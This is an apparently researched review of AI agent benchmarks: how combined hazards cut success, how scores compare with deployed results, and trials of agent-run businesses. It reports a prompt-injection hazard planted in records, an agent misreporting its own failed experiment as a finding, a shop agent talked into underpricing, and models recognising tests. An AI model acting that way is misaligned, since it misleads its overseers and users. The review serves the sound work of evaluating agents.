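Researchers commonly use two methods to predict the combined loss. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks normally, 60% with vague requests and 50% with faulty tools. If the losses of 20 and 30 points simply add, the agent will solve 30% with both. If each condition instead removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present, the agent will solve 80 × 0.75 × 0.625 = 37.5%. A result of 35% would be better than the first prediction and worse than the second, so researchers need to state which one they use. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), a study of language models given non-native English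 and typing errors, uses simple addition. It cautions that scores have limits, since an agent that starts at 30% can't lose 20 points twice.

To measure an interaction between two conditions, researchers need four versions of each task: one with neither condition, one with each alone and one with both. Each further condition doubles the number of versions, so a full test of four conditions needs 16. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts of a harness. On a question-answering benchmark, a small model averaged 0.233 on a 0-to-1 accuracy scale with only tools, and 0.177 with all five parts. The parts were supposed to help, so their benefits were not additive.

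Lia and Roy Dipta used a cheaper design for the four hazards they added to AppWorld:

- One of the user's contacts asks for something that contradicts the user's instructions.
- Text in a record tells whoever reads it to do something unrelated.
- A message suggests a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- The agent makes a change and gets a server error that doesn't show whether the change went through.

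Each task has a version without hazards, a version with each hazard that fits it, and a version with all of them. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% without hazards to 31.3% with all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%, which is slightly more points than average but a smaller share of its successes (42%, compared with 55%). Bad luck can't explain drops this large. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the tasks without hazards in a single attempt, but only 44% of the tasks with all hazards even with four attempts.

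The contact's contradictory request was the most damaging hazard on average. Agents lost 42.2% of tasks when it was the only hazard, so it probably accounts for much of the combined loss. The tasks may exaggerate its effect, because most of them include an instruction to read the user's messages or emails. The clean version includes this instruction too, but an agent might take it as a sign that the contact's request is part of the job.

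Lia and Roy Dipta count an interaction when a type of failure appears with all four hazards together but with none of them alone. With one attempt per version, some of these cases will be due to chance. The design also can't show which hazards interact, because no version combines just two or three of them. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns τ²-bench into phone calls and tests noise, accents and interruptions separately and all together, but also not in pairs. Three voice models solved 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio and 26% to 38% with all three conditions added.

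*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested combinations of reworded requests and tool faults, using 20 tasks and two old models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 96.88% to 84.0% when both were applied, but Gupta doesn't report an interaction between them, and the published scores aren't precise enough to calculate one. Each combination had 80 runs, and 96.88% of 80 is 77.5, which isn't a whole number, so that score apparently mixes different conditions.

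*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) provides the clearest test of pairs of behaviours. Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, played doctors who questioned a simulated patient and then made a diagnosis. They diagnosed cooperative patients correctly in 79% of consultations on average. The table compares results for four of the six pairs with the prediction that each behaviour removes the same share of successes.

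| Patient's behaviour | First alone (%) | Second alone (%) | Predicted for both (%) | Observed with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents symptoms, withholds facts | 56 | 69 | 49 | 40 |
| Invents symptoms, speaks incoherently | 56 | 81 | 58 | 41 |
| Withholds facts, denies findings | 69 | 68 | 60 | 60 |
| Withholds facts, dominates the conversation | 69 | 71 | 62 | 67 |

Incoherent speech didn't reduce accuracy by itself, but it lowered it by about 15 points when the patient was also inventing symptoms. Testing each behaviour separately would have missed this effect. The last pair of behaviours reduced accuracy less than predicted, perhaps because both keep the same facts from the doctor, so combining them hides little more than either does alone.

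These doctors only ask questions, so the results may not carry over to agents that use tools. The worst combinations may also include cases that are impossible to diagnose. Luo and colleagues kept only cases that at least one model could diagnose with a cooperative patient, but they didn't repeat this check with uncooperative ones. In one script, a patient with a harmless form of vertigo invents slurred speech and blurred vision, which suggest a type of stroke. Without an examination, a good human doctor might make the same mistake.

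## Benchmark scores compared with results in actual use

A benchmark can have solvable tasks, a correct checker and repeatable results and still be a poor guide to how an agent will do at work. Its predictive validity is how well its scores forecast results in deployment. Measuring this requires a benchmark score and a success rate in actual use for each of many agents. Published work rarely has both, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from benchmarks made from recorded sessions, experts who judge an agent's work as they would a colleague's, and a few real businesses run by an agent.

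### Tasks taken from recorded sessions

The 200 tasks in DuMateBench come from DuMate, a production agent platform with millions of users. In one task, the agent must produce 20 slides and an inspection report. In another, it must write a report on a power company's shares. Niu and colleagues chose one request from each session and cut the session's record just before that request. With help from Claude Opus 4.8, they merged everything the user had said about the request into a single instruction and restored the files that existed at the time.

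Each agent works in an isolated container with two processor cores, 8 GB of memory and a 30-minute limit. Some of the software a task needs may be missing, and the user's old and irrelevant files stay in the workspace. Every 45 seconds, each of three network faults has a chance of starting (35%, 45% and 25%), so at least one begins about 73% of the time (1 − 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.75). These kinds of problems are realistic, but the paper doesn't compare their frequency with that on the platform, and real users may see far fewer faults.

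The final score is 30% checklist and 70% quality, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the checks confirm only that a file exists, opens and has the required content. The table shows final scores on a 100-point scale for five harnesses and four models, all from mid-2026. The last column shows the Opus 4.8 scores from a second run, for which the researchers added backups, outdated versions and conflicting copies for up to ten files per task.

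| Harness | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, extra files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 81.5 | 80.5 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 83.8 |
| Hermes | 80.4 | 75.3 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 61.7 |
| Claude Code | 78.3 | 66.7 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 62.9 |
| OpenCode | 69.1 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 69.4 |
| OpenClaw | 78.0 | 72.5 | 78.9 | 58.2 | 48.7 |

An agent that passes five of six checks still gets most of the credit, so these scores are not success rates. The paper counts a task as complete only when every check passes, but its main results do not report the share of tasks completed. In one failed run, the agent made all 20 slides, spent its remaining time checking them for text that overflowed by a few pixels, and never exported them.

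Scores depended heavily on the harness. Opus 4.8 had the best score of all with DuMate and the worst with OpenClaw. The extra files moved OpenCode from fourth to second, because the scores of Hermes and Claude Code fell nearly twice as much as its own. DuMate's score fell least, but several of the researchers also worked on DuMate, and its users supplied the tasks.

### What the cleaning removes

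Niu and colleagues dropped sessions with a single message or little use of tools or files, as well as tasks with unresolved ambiguity, unrecoverable files or private information. These exclusions are reasonable, since nobody can score a task without knowing what the user wanted. But they remove both easy requests that agents would mostly have handled and very vague ones that they would mostly have failed, so the net effect on scores is unknown.

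Merging the messages also makes it look as if the user stated every requirement at the start, even if they first asked for a report, then for a shorter one, then for a different chart. As a result, although DuMateBench's tasks also come from real users, they lack most of the vagueness that RealSWE took from real prompts in SWE-chat.

The sessions record how people reacted to the work they got, so they could have been used to test whether benchmark scores predict results in actual use. Niu and colleagues removed everything after the cut point so that agents couldn't see the original solution, and they don't compare benchmark scores with how the sessions ended.

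CursorBench, from the company behind the Cursor code editor, also draws on recorded use. Its data are closed, so outsiders can't check which sessions the company kept or how it cleaned them. But a model can't have memorised the answers if the data are private. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which is unrelated to RealSWE, uses code licensed from private companies for tasks such as billing and tax calculations. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, but the benchmark's ten tasks are too few to represent company software in general.

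### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A natural standard for useful work on an open-source project is whether a maintainer, the person in charge of the code, would merge the change into the project. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest applied this standard to 296 patches that agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all now superseded. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

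Maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The agents' scores are divided by this baseline, so an agent whose patches maintainers would merge for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

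The review was lenient because the maintainers ignored missing tests, but it was also strict because the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. Human contributors can normally revise their work after a review.

Asking maintainers to read every patch is slow. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) instead has them write down their standards in advance. It comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. A patch scores 0 if it fails a blocking criterion, which is a requirement it must meet for the maintainer to merge it. Other patches get a weighted score. Some criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one function also fixes the same bug in a similar function nearby.

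| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, has since scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

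The gap between the first and last of these eight models grew from 11 points on the older version to 28 on version 2.0, and SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. A buyer who used the older scores to choose between SWE-2 and Grok 4.7 would have picked the model that scores lower on version 2.0. The change can't all be attributed to stricter grading, because version 2.0 also has larger tasks from more projects.

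It is also uncertain how well these scores match real merge decisions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro, which is good evidence that its rubrics catch bad patches that tests miss. But a rubric's criteria are written before anyone has seen the patch, whereas a maintainer can object to a problem nobody listed or accept an unusual solution.

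### Office work judged by an employer

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested agents against the standards it applies to its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning experiments, each with a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

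Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty responses as an important finding about the models. One such mistake can spoil an otherwise good report, so a score of 65% overstates how close the work was to usable.

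Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and Hong (2026) gives the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the standard, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Top benchmark scores therefore don't guarantee acceptable work, at least at this employer. The index could still rank models correctly by how much of the work they get right, but six models and a few tasks aren't enough to tell.

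### Businesses run by agents

The most direct evidence comes from agents that serve real customers, but papers sometimes use "deployment" more loosely. *τ^τ-Bench*, for example, uses simulated customers for its "production traffic". The best agent-built service passed 23.9% of those conversations, compared with 82.2% for one built by experts. This is a useful comparison of builders, but it doesn't show how either service would perform with real customers.

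In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model lost money, and staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far too cheaply, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In a second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, the business became profitable. Anthropic had also rewritten the agent's instructions and given it new tools, so the improvement can't be attributed to the newer models alone. The agent still agreed to requests so readily that some staff could exploit it.

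Andon Labs later gave an agent called Luna a public shop to run in San Francisco. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August 2026, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten its own written policy and needed a reminder. Pandey (2026) adds in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, and that agents like Luna have trouble acting without a prompt. Agents in Vending-Bench had similar memory lapses, so the simulation revealed a weakness that also appeared in a real shop.

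Profits are harder to interpret. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money quickly. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a much more positive account of a Stockholm café two weeks after an agent took over, but two weeks of sales don't show whether a café can pay its rent. Neither business has a similar human-managed one nearby for comparison, and many human-managed shops also fail.

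The newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, at least compares several models under the same rules. Andon Labs had three models start five online businesses each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and no human help, and that the rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. The businesses opened on November 30.

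| Model | Sales in five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three models, and such an agent can also pass many τ-bench airline tasks. Few new businesses make a profit in 77 hours, so this result mostly measures how cautiously each model spent. Over a year, the model that found 11 customers might do better. The simulated Vending-Bench games also used different models, so we don't yet know whether success there carries over to actual use.

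### Why a benchmark can understate usefulness

Most of this evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate how well agents perform in actual use, but there are good reasons to expect agents to do better than their scores in some deployments. Users can correct an agent, as the simulated developer did in UserSWE, where every agent solved far more tasks by the eighth turn than on the first. Many of the patches that maintainers rejected for poor style could probably have been fixed after one review comment. Operators can also add tools and rewrite instructions, as Anthropic did for its shop.

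People also choose which work to hand over to agents. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An agent that fails most of Epoch's tasks is therefore already useful to Epoch. Benchmarks can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular change to a program can be too strict for other correct solutions, and other reviews have found further checker errors.

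Even an agent that often fails can save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes w minutes to do by hand, checking the agent's attempt takes r minutes, and the attempt is good enough with probability p. If the user discards bad attempts and starts again, the average time is r + (1 − p)w. This is less than w whenever

p > r / w

For a task that takes an hour by hand and ten minutes to check, the agent saves time if it succeeds more than 17% of the time. If checking takes 40 minutes, it has to succeed more than 67% of the time. The calculation assumes the user notices every bad attempt. A missed error, such as a wrong figure in a finished report, could do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

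These effects also make deployed success rates hard to compare. If users learn to give an agent only simple tasks, its success rate rises even though the agent hasn't improved. An agent can therefore score 45% on a benchmark and succeed at 80% of the tasks users give it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in actual use. Invented names, unusually tidy records or a request that no customer would make can make a test recognisable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports increased signs that the model recognised when it was in an evaluation. This matters more for conduct than for ability, since a model can follow a rule only when it recognises a test, but recognising a test doesn't enable it to solve a problem beyond its skill. Adding deployment conditions could make a test harder to recognise,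 or easier if the added faults look artificial.

### A direct test of predictive validity

No published study appears to have checked whether modified benchmarks predict deployed success better than the originals. The maintainers' reviews come close to such a check, but they covered five models and only the original SWE-bench Verified. The two studies that replaced simulated τ-bench customers with people each tested one agent, and the people were role-playing customers.

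Researchers could run a suitable study in a company's customer service department. They would first test every agent on both the original and the modified benchmark, using the company's harness. The company would then assign incoming requests to the agents at random, so that no agent got the easier requests. The researchers would have to fix the modified benchmark's settings before seeing any results from customers. Otherwise they could adjust the rate of tool failures until the benchmark scores matched those results.

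The study also needs a good definition of success. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such tests, though it hasn't yet been validated with data. The method distinguishes between completing a task, fulfilling a service and creating value for the people involved. For example, an agent booking travel might book the right trip without the required approval, or book it correctly but need so much supervision that the customer would rather have done it alone. Researchers running the study could therefore record whether the customer's problem stayed solved, whether the agent broke a rule, and how many minutes staff spent helping.

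For each benchmark, they would then calculate the correlation between its scores and deployed success. The main difficulty is the number of agents. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 for the original benchmark and 0.8 for the modified one. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r across n agents is

tanh(artanh r ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

| Agents | Interval for the original (r = 0.6) | Interval for the modified benchmark (r = 0.8) |
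|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 to 0.87 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

With 12 agents, the intervals overlap so much that the modified benchmark might be no better, however many customers each agent serves. Comparing the two correlations directly would be more precise, because both come from the same agents, but 12 would probably still be too few. Combining several models with several harnesses, as DuMateBench does, gives more agents with little extra work. But agents that share a model tend to succeed and fail together, so 20 such combinations provide less evidence than 20 unrelated agents.

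Researchers should also report separately whether the modified benchmark predicts the ranking of agents and whether it predicts their success rates. If a modification lowers every score by 15 points, the average may come closer to the success rate in deployment, but the ranking stays the same, so the change doesn't help a buyer choose an agent.

A company with only one agent can still run a smaller check by comparing logged requests during which a tool timed out with those during which every tool worked. If the modified benchmark predicts a 20-point drop from timeouts and the drop in the logs is only 5 points, the benchmark's faults are probably too severe or too frequent. Timeouts are more common at busy times, when requests may also be harder, so the company would need to compare requests of the same kind from the same hours.
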